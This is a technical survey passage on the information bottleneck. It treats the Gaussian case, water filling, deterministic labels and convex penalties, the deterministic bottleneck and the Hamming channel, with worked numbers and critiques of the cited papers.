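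Variables are jointly Gaussian if every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Their means and covariances then determine the whole distribution, and the means can be set to zero because they don't affect information. Differential entropy, h(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, replaces ordinary entropy. It can be negative, but its differences give mutual information. For a Gaussian of variance v it equals ½ log(2πe·v), so information is half the logarithm of the factor by which the variance shrinks. If knowing a Gaussian summary reduces the variance of X to a quarter of its original value, the summary carries 1 bit about X.

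### One dimension

Let X and Y each have variance 1, with correlation r. Then Y equals rX plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 − r². Let T be X plus Gaussian noise of its own. If T carries R bits about X, it leaves X with a variance of 2^(−2R), and so leaves Y with a variance of r² · 2^(−2R) + 1 − r². Hence

I(T;Y) = −½ log[1 − r²(1 − 2^(−2R))].

With r = 0.9, the first bit about X gives 0.67 bits about Y, the second 0.35 and the third 0.12. The total cannot exceed I(X;Y), which is 1.20 bits.

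Differentiating with respect to R gives the slope of this curve,

1/beta = r² · 2^(−2R) / [1 − r² + r² · 2^(−2R)].

At R = 0 the slope is r², so T is empty until beta exceeds 1/r². Above that threshold, solving for R gives

R = ½ log[(beta − 1) · r²/(1 − r²)].

The same threshold applies to the noisy coin, since the correlation between a fair bit and its noisy copy is 1 − 2a. At large beta, T can record at most one bit about the coin, whereas an exact copy of a continuous X would take infinitely many. In the Gaussian case, every doubling of beta − 1 therefore continues to add half a bit to T.

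Pichler and Koliander (2018) proved in *Information Bottleneck on General Alphabets* that, for continuous variables too, the bottleneck curve is the exact limit of what codes for long blocks can achieve. Chechik and colleagues had concluded that information about a continuous variable no longer counts actual encoding bits, because no finite message can reproduce the variable exactly. That conclusion is too pessimistic for the bottleneck, which doesn't require exact reproduction.

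### Why the noise should be Gaussian

So far the formula describes only one kind of encoder. Chechik and colleagues give an intuition for why no other kind does better. Jointly Gaussian variables are related only linearly, so a linear projection of X captures everything X reveals about Y. This doesn't explain why the noise should be Gaussian, since an encoder could also blur the projection by rounding it or by adding noise of another shape.

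The proof uses the entropy power inequality, which plays the part that Mrs. Gerber's Lemma played for the coin. The entropy power of a variable is the variance of a Gaussian with the same differential entropy. The inequality says that when two independent variables are added, the entropy power of the sum is at least the sum of their entropy powers. Dikshtein, Weinberger and Shamai (2022), in *On Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Processes*, write the argument out in a few lines:

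- Any T with I(X;T) = R, Gaussian or not, leaves X with an entropy power of 2^(−2R), computed from the average entropy h(X|T).
- Y is rX plus noise of variance 1 − r². By the Markov condition, that noise is independent of T as well as of X.
- The entropy power of Y given T is therefore at least r² · 2^(−2R) + 1 − r².

Gaussian noise achieves exactly this, so the formula gives the whole bottleneck curve. The formula also rules out the gap that appeared with the biased coin, where a useful encoder existed while the trivial solution was still stable. The maximal correlation of a jointly Gaussian pair is |r|, so the trivial solution becomes unstable at beta = 1/r², the same value at which it stops being optimal.

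### Two directions

Suppose X and Y each have two coordinates, and those of X have variance 1. The first coordinates of X and Y have correlation 0.9, the second coordinates have correlation 0.5, and the two pairs are independent of each other. Both information terms are then sums over the pairs, so each coordinate follows the one-dimensional formula at the same beta. The threshold is 1/0.81, or about 1.23, for the first coordinate and 1/0.25, or 4, for the second.

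| Beta | Bits about first coordinate | Bits about second coordinate | I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1.84 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 3.17 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| infinite | infinite | infinite | 1.41 |

Why does the best encoder ignore the second coordinate for so long, when it could divide its bits from the start? The first coordinate initially returns 0.81 bits about Y for each bit about X, and the second returns 0.25. As T describes the first coordinate more finely, its rate of return falls, and after 1.84 bits it has fallen to 0.25. Only then is the second coordinate worth a first fraction of a bit. (Chechik and colleagues' printed formula for this switching point lacks a factor of one half and would put it at 3.68 bits.)

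Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025), in *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*, add a simple description of the switch. At that point the first coordinate has 0.21 bits about Y left to give, and 0.21 bits is also everything the second coordinate could ever give. This is no coincidence. For any coordinate in use, the formulas above put the relevant information still missing at

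½ log[beta/(beta − 1)],

which doesn't depend on the correlation. From the switch onwards the two coordinates are in the same position, and T divides every further bit equally between them. Raising beta from 4 to 5 adds 0.21 bits to each.

Unlike the input bits on the noisy line with blanks, a coordinate enters T gradually, starting from an infinitely noisy description.

### Finding the directions

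Real measurements rarely arrive as independent pairs. The general solution first finds the projections of X that behave like them. Let Σx be the covariance matrix of X and Σx|y the covariance matrix that remains once Y is known, which for Gaussian variables is the same whatever value Y takes. The directions are the left eigenvectors v of the matrix

Σx|y Σx⁻¹,

meaning the vectors that the matrix only rescales when it multiplies them from the right. The eigenvalue λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the projection's variance that survives once Y is known. A small λ marks a direction that Y says a lot about, and 1 − λ is the squared correlation r² of the one-dimensional case. Each direction switches on at

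beta = 1/(1 − λ).

If the noise in each coordinate of T has variance 1, the optimal encoder multiplies the projection by a weight α, where

α² = [beta(1 − λ) − 1] / (λs)

and s is the variance of the projection. At the threshold the weight is zero, so T changes continuously even though its number of dimensions jumps.

To derive this, Chechik and colleagues write T as AX plus noise and set the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to A to zero. When T has a single coordinate, A is a row vector and the condition becomes

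[(beta − 1)/beta] · [(A Σx|y Aᵀ + 1)/(A Σx Aᵀ + 1)] · A = A Σx|y Σx⁻¹.

The factor multiplying A on the left is a number, so A must be either zero or an eigenvector, and setting that number equal to λ fixes the length of A. With several coordinates, the rows of A are combinations of eigenvectors. Any selection of directions past their thresholds satisfies the condition, but each additional direction lowers the objective, so the optimum includes every direction past its threshold.

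The individual rows of A are not unique, because applying any invertible transformation, such as a rotation, to T's coordinates changes neither information term. Galstyan and colleagues therefore find optimal encoders whose coordinates are correlated and point in directions that are not perpendicular.

Their main application is prediction. Suppose a mass on a spring receives random kicks, with damping just strong enough to prevent oscillation. X is its present position and velocity, and Y is its position and velocity about a sixth of an undamped period later. The formulas above give squared correlations of 0.789 and 0.023. With position and velocity measured in units of their standard deviations, the first direction is position plus 0.41 times velocity, and it switches on at beta = 1.27. The perpendicular direction switches on only at beta = 43. For most values of beta that anyone would try,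 the best summary is therefore one noisy number that combines position and velocity.

The alternating algorithm from the discrete case also works here. A Gaussian encoder stays Gaussian after each round, so a round only has to update two matrices. When A is small, a round multiplies each direction's weight by about beta(1 − λ), which exceeds 1 exactly when the direction is past its threshold. Chechik and colleagues tested this on a four-dimensional problem, at a beta where two directions are past their thresholds. From ten random starts, the algorithm reached the correct weights within 20 rounds. The weights of the other two directions shrank toward zero, so the dimension of T did not have to be set in advance.

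Zaidi and colleagues use the reciprocal convention but quote the thresholds 1/(1 − λ) without converting them. Under their objective, each direction should switch on when the multiplier falls below 1 − λ.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Statisticians had known these directions since 1935, when Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlation analysis. It finds the projections of X and Y with the highest possible correlation, then the next-best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For X it finds the same eigenvectors as the Gaussian bottleneck, and its correlations are the square roots of 1 − λ. The method treats X and Y alike, whereas the bottleneck compresses only X.

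Canonical correlation analysis does not determine how finely to record each projection, because multiplying a projection by a constant leaves its correlation unchanged. In the classical practice that Chechik and colleagues describe, a significance test determines how many directions to keep, and each direction's correlation serves as its weight. In the two-coordinate example, that gives weights of 0.9 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.8. At beta = 5 the bottleneck weights are 4.01 and 0.58, a ratio of 6.9. This ratio falls towards 3.6 as beta grows, so no beta reproduces the classical weighting.

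Chechik and colleagues expected the difference to matter for sensors that can transmit only a few bits, and for fields such as brain imaging, where researchers read the weights as a ranking of factors. The sensor case is stronger because a sensor has a real limit on its message, and the bottleneck weights are optimal for that limit. Someone interpreting a brain scan has no such limit, so the ranking's proportions would depend on an arbitrary choice of beta.

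### Signals that extend over time

Samples of a sound or a sensor reading usually depend on one another. Dikshtein and colleagues treat X and Y as stationary Gaussian processes, which are endless sequences whose joint statistics don't change over time. Over long stretches the different frequencies of such signals are effectively independent, so each frequency f acts as a direction of its own. Let c(f) be the squared correlation between X and Y at that frequency, and define

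Γ(f) = c(f)/(1 − c(f)) and θ = 1/(beta − 1).

The optimal T uses only the frequencies where Γ(f) exceeds θ. Its information per sample is

about X: ½ ∫ log[Γ(f)/θ] df,

about Y: ½ ∫ log[(1 + Γ(f))/(1 + θ)] df,

with both integrals over those frequencies, measured in cycles per sample from −½ to ½. Engineers call this water filling. Γ is a landscape, θ is the water level, and frequencies under water get no bits. Raising beta lowers the water. If c is 0.81 over half of the band and 0.25 over the rest, the two halves switch on at 1.23 and 4 as before, and at beta = 5 the signal takes 1.13 bits per sample, the average of 2.05 and 0.21. When the spectrum is smooth, there are no separate switches, and the usable bands widen gradually.

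Dikshtein and colleagues also describe an encoder that processes the signal one sample at a time. It filters X, predicts each new value from its own earlier outputs, and passes on only the prediction error with noise of variance θ added. In theory this reaches the optimum exactly, but a real device can only approximate it. Two of the filters are time reversals of each other, so at least one needs future samples, and approximating it requires a delay. A real device would also round the error instead of adding Gaussian noise. Dikshtein and colleagues suggest rounding many values jointly, which makes the rounding error nearly Gaussian.

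### What depends on Gaussianity

The Gaussian case is solvable even though its objective is not always convex. Chechik and colleagues plot the objective for a two-coordinate X and a single Y, all with variance 1, where the coordinates of X have covariances of 0.1 and 0.2 with Y. The only useful direction has λ = 0.95 and switches on at beta = 20. At beta = 15 the minimum is at A = 0, and at beta = 100 there are two equal minima, A and −A, with higher values between them.

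The Gaussian problem is solvable because covariances describe the entire dependence between X and Y. A change of coordinates splits the problem into independent pairs of variables, the entropy power inequality gives the optimum for each pair, and the last step is to divide bits among the pairs' concave curves. Without joint Gaussianity, covariances no longer describe the entire dependence, even if each variable is Gaussian on its own. For example, let X be Gaussian with mean zero, and let Y be X or −X, depending on a fair coin. Y is then Gaussian too, and its correlation with X is zero, so the Gaussian formula would give zero information between them. But X determines the magnitude of Y exactly, so a good summary would record the magnitude of X, which is not a linear projection.

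The formula still gives a guarantee in such cases. Dikshtein, Weinberger and Shamai (2022) prove in *The Compound Information Bottleneck Outlook* that, among all pairs in which X and Y are each Gaussian with a correlation of at least r, the jointly Gaussian pair with correlation r is the worst. Someone who knows only the correlation can therefore use X plus Gaussian noise and count on at least the I(T;Y) in the formula, though the guaranteed amount may be zero, as the sign-flipping example shows.

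*Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* points out that for other continuous distributions, finding even a local optimum can require intractable integrals. Neural encoders keep the Gaussian noise, replace the linear projection with a nonlinear function, and optimise bounds instead of the exact objective.

In *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, Ngampruetikorn and Schwab (2023) keep the Gaussian variables but replace mutual information with measures based on the Rényi and Jeffreys divergences. They again obtain an exact solution, with similar transitions.

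*Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (2026) starts from the fact that replacing X with a sufficient statistic leaves the optimum unchanged. In the Gaussian case, the best linear prediction of Y from X is sufficient. This explains without calculus why T never needs more directions than that prediction has independent coordinates. For example, if X consists of a thousand measurements of a single Gaussian quantity, T needs at most one direction. The paper also states a nonlinear version of the reduction. The same reasoning extends the Gaussian formula to some non-Gaussian inputs. If X is strongly skewed, as income is, but its logarithm is jointly Gaussian with Y, the optimal T is the logarithm of X plus Gaussian noise.

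## Labels fixed by the input: when changing beta does not trace the curve

With Gaussian variables, every beta above the first threshold gives a different summary. When the input determines the target, so that Y = f(X) for some function f, the bottleneck curve has a simple exact formula, but varying beta in the Lagrangian yields almost none of its points. Most image-classification datasets are like this, because each picture has one label. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that the target is still a function of the input even where human labellers would disagree, if each picture appears only once in the training data and so has only one label there.

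### The curve and its corner

For every T, I(T;Y) is at most I(X;T), by the data processing inequality, and at most H(Y). If T carries at most R bits about X, it therefore carries at most min(R, H(Y)) bits about Y.

A very simple encoder reaches this limit. It computes the label f(x), outputs it with probability s, and otherwise outputs a blank. The blank appears independently of the picture, so someone who sees it still has H(Y) bits of uncertainty about the label, while someone who sees a label has none. Hence I(T;Y) = s · H(Y). Once the label is known, nothing else in the picture affects T, so the waste is zero and I(X;T) is also s · H(Y). Letting s run from 0 to 1 covers every budget up to H(Y), and beyond that T = Y already carries all there is. The curve is

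largest I(T;Y) at limit R = min{R, H(Y)}.

With ten equally likely classes, H(Y) is 3.32 bits. The curve rises with slope 1 to the corner at (3.32, 3.32) and then stays flat. A budget of 2 bits corresponds to s = 0.602.

The trouble appears in the Lagrangian, which equals the waste minus (beta − 1) · I(T;Y). For beta above 1, the lowest conceivable value has no waste and the full H(Y) bits about the label, and T = Y achieves both at once. Suppose there are 60,000 different pictures, 6,000 from each class:

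| What T records | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective at beta = 1 | at 1.5 | at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Which of two groups of five classes | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| The label half the time, else a blank | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0 | −0.83 | −3.32 |
| The label | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 | −1.66 | −6.64 |
| The whole picture | 15.87 | 3.32 | 12.55 | 10.89 | 5.91 |

Keeping only the label is the best encoding at beta = 1.5, at beta = 3, and at every other finite beta above 1. These values correspond to lines with slopes between 0 and 1 in the plane of I(T;X) and I(T;Y), and all such lines touch the curve at the same corner. At beta = 1, every encoder that keeps only information about the label is equally good, so the whole sloping segment is optimal. In the limit of infinite beta, only I(T;Y) counts, so keeping the whole picture is as good as keeping only the label.

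Annealing doesn't help trace the curve either. In the calculation with small leans, averaging doesn't change a pattern that depends only on the label. With ten classes, there are nine such independent patterns, and all nine start to grow as soon as beta passes 1.

This is convenient for someone who wants the corner, since the choice of beta hardly matters. Kolchinsky and colleagues also note that anyone who knows f can write down the other points with the blanking encoder, without optimisation.

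### Replacing the picture by its label

*Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* explains the corner through sufficient statistics. When Y = f(X), the label is itself a sufficient statistic of the picture, so it can take the picture's place without changing the minimum. The Lagrangian becomes

I(Y;T) − beta · I(T;Y) = (1 − beta) · I(T;Y).

Both terms now measure the same quantity, so there is no tradeoff between them. The minimum is 0 up to beta = 1 and (1 − beta) · H(Y) beyond it. Plotted against beta, the minimum is two straight lines with a kink at 1.

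Joss Armstrong, the paper's author, also shows that an encoder that uses X directly instead of a sufficient statistic S retains exactly I(X;T|S) extra bits, with no gain in information about Y. An encoder whose Lagrangian is within 0.1 bits of the optimum can therefore retain at most 0.1 bits about details of the picture beyond its label. Under logarithmic loss, the best code that uses only S also performs as well as the best code that uses X, for every block length and number of messages.

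Armstrong traces the idea to a brief remark by Harremoës and Tishby in 2007 and believes nobody had taken it up since. But Xu and Zheng (2025) had already proved the result for finite alphabets in *Separable Computation of Information Measures*, where they also allow a sufficient statistic in place of Y.

For photographs, the reduction shrinks the optimisation to a table with one row per class. Using the result on a new photograph still requires computing f(x), which is the classification problem itself. The theorem also requires exact sufficiency, so it gives no guarantee for a statistic that keeps nearly all the relevant information.

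### Optimal summaries with little to recommend them

People often hope that moving down the curve will reveal a sensible hierarchy of categories. Kolchinsky and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where one might expect a shorter summary to merge border collies with golden retrievers and teapots with coffeepots.

The objective does not favour one optimal encoder over another at the same point on the slope. The blanking encoder, which compresses only by dropping the label at random, is optimal at every point. Any merger of classes is also optimal. For example, ten equally likely classes can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and each gives exactly 1 bit on both axes. So does the encoder that outputs the label 30.1 per cent of the time and a blank otherwise. To prefer one of these, a user needs some measure of similarity between classes,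 which the joint distribution of X and Y does not contain when every picture has a single certain label.

### Layers of an accurate classifier

A deep neural network passes a picture through a series of layers, each computed from the one before. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that these layers lie at different points along a trade-off, with later layers compressing the picture more but keeping less information about the label. Their demonstration used an artificial dataset with noisy labels.

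Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the layers of a classifier that makes no errors on the data cannot trade information about the label Y for compression. The last layer determines Y, so it carries H(Y) bits about Y, which is the most any layer can carry. By the data processing inequality, earlier layers can't carry less. Later layers may still hold less information about the input, but all the layers lie on the flat part of the curve, where the information about Y stays at H(Y).

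A few errors change little. Fano's inequality, a standard bound, says that if someone can guess the label from a layer with error probability e, the remaining uncertainty is at most

h(e) + e · log(number of classes − 1).

For ten classes and a 1 per cent error rate, this is 0.11 bits. The layers' information about the label can differ by at most that much, out of 3.32 bits. The argument does not settle whether training compresses the later layers, which was the more disputed part of the proposal. In networks where some connections skip layers, the argument applies to any groups of neurons that form a chain, with each group computed from the one before.

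### Labels that are almost certain

A little label noise makes the curve bend, but only slightly. Let ε be the sum of the absolute differences between the actual joint probabilities and those of some deterministic labelling, with ε at most 1/2. Converted to the convention used here, Kolchinsky and colleagues' bounds on the optimal T at any beta above 1 are

H(Y) − γ · beta/(beta − 1) ≤ I(T;Y) ≤ H(Y),

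H(Y) − γ · beta/(beta − 1) ≤ I(X;T) ≤ H(Y) + γ · beta,

where γ = 3ε log(1/ε) + 5ε log(number of classes).

If one picture in a thousand has a wrong label and there are ten equally likely classes, ε is 0.002 and γ is 0.087 bits. At beta = 2, T must then carry between 3.15 and 3.32 bits about the label and between 3.15 and 3.50 bits about the picture, so it is still close to the corner. With one wrong label in a hundred, γ rises to 0.67 bits, and the bound at beta = 2 guarantees only 1.98 bits about the label. The other two results also hold approximately. For every budget R, some blanking encoder comes within γ of the curve, and Fano's inequality limits how far the layers can differ.

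In the noisy coin example, the useful range of beta narrows as the noise falls. When the noise flips 10 per cent of the bits, the information T holds about X rises from zero to 0.92 bits as beta goes from 1.56 to 2.72. When it flips one bit in a thousand, the same change happens between 1.004 and 1.023. The intermediate summaries still exist, but a user would have to search a very small interval to find them, and an imperfect solver could easily skip it.

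### A curved penalty

The Lagrangian fails because its lines of equal value are straight and so is the curve. Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring the compression term. In the convention used here, one minimises

I(X;T)² − beta · I(T;Y).

Write F(R) for the height of the bottleneck curve at R. The best encoder with R bits about X scores R² − beta · F(R), and where F is smooth the minimum satisfies

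2R = beta · F′(R).

The left side rises steadily with R, while the right side never rises because the curve is concave. The two sides can be equal at only one value of R, so each beta selects a single point even where the curve is straight.

With ten equally likely classes, F′ is 1 along the sloped part of the curve, so the solution there is R = beta/2. A beta of 1 gives half a bit, 2 gives one bit and 4 gives two. Every beta from 6.64 upwards gives the corner, where F′ drops from 1 to 0. Squaring also changes the meaning of beta. Values below 1 now give useful summaries, because the squared term is tiny when R is near zero, and the solution depends on the unit of information. A beta of 2 gives one bit if the program works in bits, but one nat, or 1.44 bits, if it works in nats.

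Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019) show in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* that any increasing, strictly convex function u can replace the square, because its derivative u′ also increases. The condition becomes u′(R) = beta · F′(R). Someone who knows the curve can therefore pick a target R and compute the right beta in advance, which replaces a sweep over beta values with one optimisation. A point that solves the ordinary Lagrangian at some beta solves the new one at beta · u′(R).

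One suggestion for a curve of unknown shape is a very steep penalty, exp(η · (I(X;T) − r)), where r is the target and η is large. The penalty is negligible below the target and soon becomes enormous above it, so nearly any beta gives roughly r bits. With deterministic labels, η = 200 and a target of 2 bits, the exact optimum has I(X;T) = 1.974 bits at beta = 1 and 1.963 bits at beta = 1/8.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

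Kolchinsky and colleagues tested both objectives on MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Their T was the output of two artificial neurons plus Gaussian noise, so it could be plotted in two dimensions. The network had two layers of 800 units before T, another layer of 800 after it, and then one output for each digit. Training minimised a bound on the objective. For each value of the multiplier, they trained the network 20 times, with 200 passes through the data each time, and kept the best run.

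The ordinary Lagrangian produced only three kinds of solution. With no penalty on I(X;T), the network kept all the information about the digit and roughly 8 nats (11.5 bits) about the image. With a moderate penalty, it placed each digit in its own compact cluster, at the corner of the curve. With a strong penalty, it mapped all the images to a single point. In theory this collapse should happen at beta = 1, but it happened at about 2.2.

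The squared penalty gave intermediate solutions. Information was in nats, and the theory for ten equal classes predicts a summary of beta/2 nats, up to the maximum of 2.30:

| Beta | Predicted I(X;T), nats | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.30 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

These solutions lay close to the theoretical curve, but mostly at the wrong places on it. At beta = 5, each of the ten digits should have had its own cluster. At beta = 2, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster, and the other eight digits shared a third. If the clusters are perfectly separate, that grouping carries 0.64 nats and scores −0.87, while groups of five, three and two digits would score better, at almost −1.00. Each mismatched solution was too compressed, as with the early collapse under the ordinary Lagrangian. Kolchinsky and colleagues list several possible causes,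 including errors in the estimate of I(X;T). The estimate was an upper bound, and overestimating I(X;T) would favour too much compression.

The groupings also supported the concern that the optima can be uninteresting. Other runs at the same beta merged different digits, with no visible relation to their shapes.

### What the curved penalty leaves unsolved

A strictly convex u fixes the amount of information in T, but many encoders can share that amount. With the squared penalty in bits and beta = 2, all 126 ways of splitting the labels into two groups of five score −1, and so does the encoder that blanks out 69.9 per cent of the labels. *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* uses the squared penalty and describes the optimum at each beta as unique, but only the point on the curve is unique, not the encoder.

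Finding an encoder is still a non-convex problem. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues treat I(T;Y) as a concave function of T in their proof, although it is convex in the encoder. Their conclusion about points on the curve still holds, because it requires only that the curve be concave. But a fast exact solver for the curved objective at every beta would trace the whole curve and so also give the minimum of the ordinary Lagrangian. Bruno and Vaccaro proved that computing this minimum is NP-hard at any fixed beta above 1.

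If u is almost straight, small changes in beta still move the solution a long way along the curve. For example, raising I(X;T) to the power 1.1 puts every point from half a bit to the corner between beta = 1.03 and 1.24. If u is very steep, wide ranges of beta give nearly the same summary, which helps when aiming for a particular point on the curve but makes it harder to draw the whole curve. In their MNIST runs, Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues found that the information in T changed in jumps as beta varied, although the theory predicts a smooth change. The levels matched the number of clusters, but the researchers had no proof of why.

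They also tried the steep penalty on TREC-6, a set of questions sorted into six types of answer. They set a target of 16 bits and report reaching it at many values of the multiplier. The training set has 5,452 questions, so T can carry at most 12.4 bits about which question it came from. On the training set, the method must therefore have controlled the network's estimate of the information rather than the information itself.

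### Charging for the size of T

Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, change the compression term in another way. They argue that people often care about the space needed to store T, which is its entropy, and so they minimise

H(T) − beta · I(T;Y).

Since I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X), the ordinary bottleneck rewards randomness in the encoder, and this version removes the reward.

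To solve it, Strouse and Schwab put back a fraction α of the reward and minimise H(T) − α · H(T|X) − beta · I(T;Y). Differentiating as for the ordinary Lagrangian gives

α · ln p(t|x) = ln p(t) − beta · D[p(y|x)‖p(y|t)] + a term that depends only on x.

At α = 1 this is the usual exponential rule. Dividing by a smaller α magnifies the differences between symbols, and as α goes to zero all the probability moves to one of them. Each input x then goes to the symbol with the largest value of

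ln p(t) − beta · D[p(y|x)‖p(y|t)].

The ln p(t) term keeps the number of clusters down. The algorithm alternates these assignments with updates of p(t) and p(y|t).

Strouse and Schwab note that the limit of the solutions might not solve the limiting problem. Still, some hard assignment is always optimal. H(T) is concave in the encoder and I(T;Y) is convex, so the objective H(T) − βI(T;Y) is concave. It therefore reaches its minimum at a corner of the set of encoders, and the corners are the deterministic encoders. The alternating algorithm may still stop at a poor hard assignment.

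On the four-input table at beta = 5, the exact pairs score −0.951 under both objectives. The slightly random encoder that was best under the ordinary objective, at −0.956, scores −0.925 under the deterministic one, because its randomness no longer lowers the score. In tests on random tables with 256 inputs and 32 labels, Strouse and Schwab found that hard encoders did nearly as well as soft ones under the ordinary objective, and their algorithm ran two to five times faster.

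The deterministic information bottleneck, which minimizes H(T) − beta · I(T;Y), has the same problem when the input fixes the label. Since H(T) is at least I(T;Y), the objective is at least (1 − beta) · H(Y) for beta above 1, and T = Y attains this minimum for every such beta. At beta = 1, every grouping of the classes ties. The blanking encoder, which randomly replaces some labels with a blank, is no longer optimal because the randomness adds to H(T). With ten equally likely classes, it needs 1.88 bits of entropy to carry 1 bit about the label. Arbitrary groupings are still optimal, so unrelated classes such as border collies and teapots can share a cluster.

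The curve changes shape when H(T) is on the horizontal axis. Only groupings of the classes touch the diagonal, and ten equal classes allow 42 combinations of group sizes, so the curve rises in steps. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that squaring H(T) lets different values of beta select different groupings. If a grouping has entropy beta/2, its point on the curve is the unique optimum.

Noisy labels leave a different kind of gap when compression is measured by H(T). In the ordinary bottleneck, choosing at random between two encoders and recording the choice in T fills any dent in the curve, because the record adds nothing to I(X;T). The record does add to H(T), so with that measure the dents remain. The Lagrangian can't reach a point inside a dent at any beta, because it finds only points where a straight line can touch the curve without crossing it. Tan, Tegmark and Chuang (2022), in *Pareto-optimal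 clustering with the primal deterministic information bottleneck*, found that almost all of the best hard clusterings in their examples lay in such dents.

They therefore drop beta and search for the largest I(T;Y) under each limit on H(T). Their search merges clusters in pairs, as Slonim and Tishby's does, but keeps every clustering that no other beats on both measures. It also continues from weaker clusterings, with a probability that falls with their distance from the best found so far. In one dataset built from group theory, the most natural clusterings stood out on the resulting frontier, although no interval of beta would have selected them. The search is a heuristic and can miss good clusterings, since the number of possible ones grows faster than exponentially with the number of inputs.

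## Three or more symbols with symmetric noise: a straight segment and an extra symbol

A bottleneck curve can have a straight segment even when the input leaves the label uncertain. In the simplest example, which extends the noisy coin, X is uniform on n symbols and Y equals X except that each of the n − 1 wrong symbols appears with probability a. Engineers call this a Hamming channel. For n = 2 it is the fair coin and its noisy copy, whose curve bends everywhere. For n ≥ 3, the curve starts with a straight segment, the best encoder jumps at one value of beta, and T sometimes needs more symbols than X has. *The Cardinality Bound on the Information Bottleneck Representations is Tight* (Benger, Asoodeh and Chen, 2023) gives the complete solution.

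The example below uses n = 3 and a = 0.1, so Y equals X 80 per cent of the time. X has 1.585 bits of entropy, and its mutual information with Y is 0.663 bits.

### The candidate function

As with the coin, choosing an encoder means choosing posteriors that average to the distribution of X. A posterior over three symbols has two free coordinates, so many posteriors leave the same uncertainty about X. Witsenhausen had already found which of these leaves the least uncertainty about Y. That posterior gives one symbol the highest probability and splits the rest equally between the other two, as in (1 − 2q, q, q).

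Write hₙ(q) for the entropy of a distribution that gives n − 1 symbols probability q each and the last symbol the rest. A symbol of T with such a posterior tells

R = log n − hₙ(q) bits about X, and

J(R) = log n − hₙ(a + (1 − na)q) bits about Y.

J(R) is the candidate function, the most that one symbol can tell about Y if it tells R bits about X. A noisy copy of X, which turns into each wrong symbol with probability q, attains it with every symbol. For the coin, J is the whole bottleneck curve. For n = 3 and a = 0.1 its values are:

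| q | R | J(R) | J(R)/R | Slope of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.4900 |
| 0.30 | 0.0140 | 0.0069 | 0.4939 | 0.4954 |
| 0.26 | 0.0661 | 0.0328 | 0.4963 | 0.4975 |
| 0.236 | 0.1160 | 0.0576 | 0.4967 | 0.4967 |
| 0.20 | 0.2140 | 0.1061 | 0.4959 | 0.4927 |
| 0.10 | 0.6630 | 0.3201 | 0.4829 | 0.4566 |
| 0 | 1.5850 | 0.6630 | 0.4183 | 0 |

The slope of J rises until R is about 0.065 bits and then falls, so J is convex at first and then concave. A bottleneck curve is always concave, so J cannot be the bottleneck curve at every R.

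Benger and colleagues prove that J has this shape for every n ≥ 3. The second derivative of J has the same sign as a certain function of q, whose third derivative is positive for all q between 0 and 1/n. From this and the values at the two ends, they show that the function crosses zero exactly once. It is positive for q near 1/n, where R is small, because of a term with the factor n − 2. For a coin (n = 2), this factor is zero and the convex part disappears. The difference comes from the coin's symmetry, since leaning away from heads is the same as leaning towards tails. This symmetry is missing with three symbols, where leaning away from one is not the same as leaning towards another.

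### The straight segment

The bottleneck curve is the upper concave envelope of J, the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. The envelope leaves the origin as a straight line, touches J at a point Rc, and follows J from there. At Rc the line from the origin has the same slope as J, so

J(Rc)/Rc = J′(Rc).

In the example this happens at Rc = 0.116 bits, where the slope is 0.4967 and beta is 2.013.

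No encoder can rise above the envelope. If symbol t carries Rt bits about X, it carries at most J(Rt) bits about Y, and an average of points on or below J lies on or below the envelope. An encoder reaches the envelope at a budget R below Rc by outputting a blank with probability 1 − R/Rc and otherwise outputting the noisy copy of X used at budget Rc. In the example, that copy is right 52.9 per cent of the time and gives each wrong symbol 23.6 per cent of the time. With a budget of 0.058 bits, T is blank half the time and carries 0.029 bits about Y.

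With three symbols, the gain over a plain noisy copy is only about 0.1 per cent of the relevant information at that budget. Benger and colleagues find that the gain can be considerable when n and a are larger. With ten symbols and a = 0.05, Y matches X 55 per cent of the time, and the straight segment extends to 1.13 bits, about a third of the entropy of X. The segment has a slope of 0.302, while J has an initial slope of 0.25, so for very small budgets the plain copy retains 17 per cent less information about Y than the mixture.

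The earlier examples of straight segments all had some impossible pairs of X and Y, because either the input fixed the label or the joint distribution split into separate blocks. In the Hamming channel every pair can occur, except in the extreme case a = 1/(n − 1), where Y never equals X. In that case J is convex throughout (the 2023 paper's text gives the opposite sign), and the entire curve is a straight line.

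### A transition that jumps

For a given beta, let φ be beta times the entropy of Y minus the entropy of X, computed at each possible posterior. With three symbols the posteriors fill a triangle and φ is a landscape over it. As beta rises, the landscape changes in this order:

- Below 2.010 it has one dip, in the centre, where the posterior is uniform and T says nothing.
- At 2.010 three more dips form, one towards each corner. They are shallower than the centre at first.
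- At 2.013 all four are equally deep, and from here on the outer three are deepest.
- At 2.041 the central dip turns into a hump.

The best encoder therefore switches at β = 2.013 from an empty summary to a noisy copy of X that carries 0.116 bits about it. The empty summary remains stable until β = 2.041, which is 1/ρ², where the maximal correlation ρ is 1 − na = 0.7. With ten symbols and a = 0.05, the two values of β are further apart, at 3.31 and 4.

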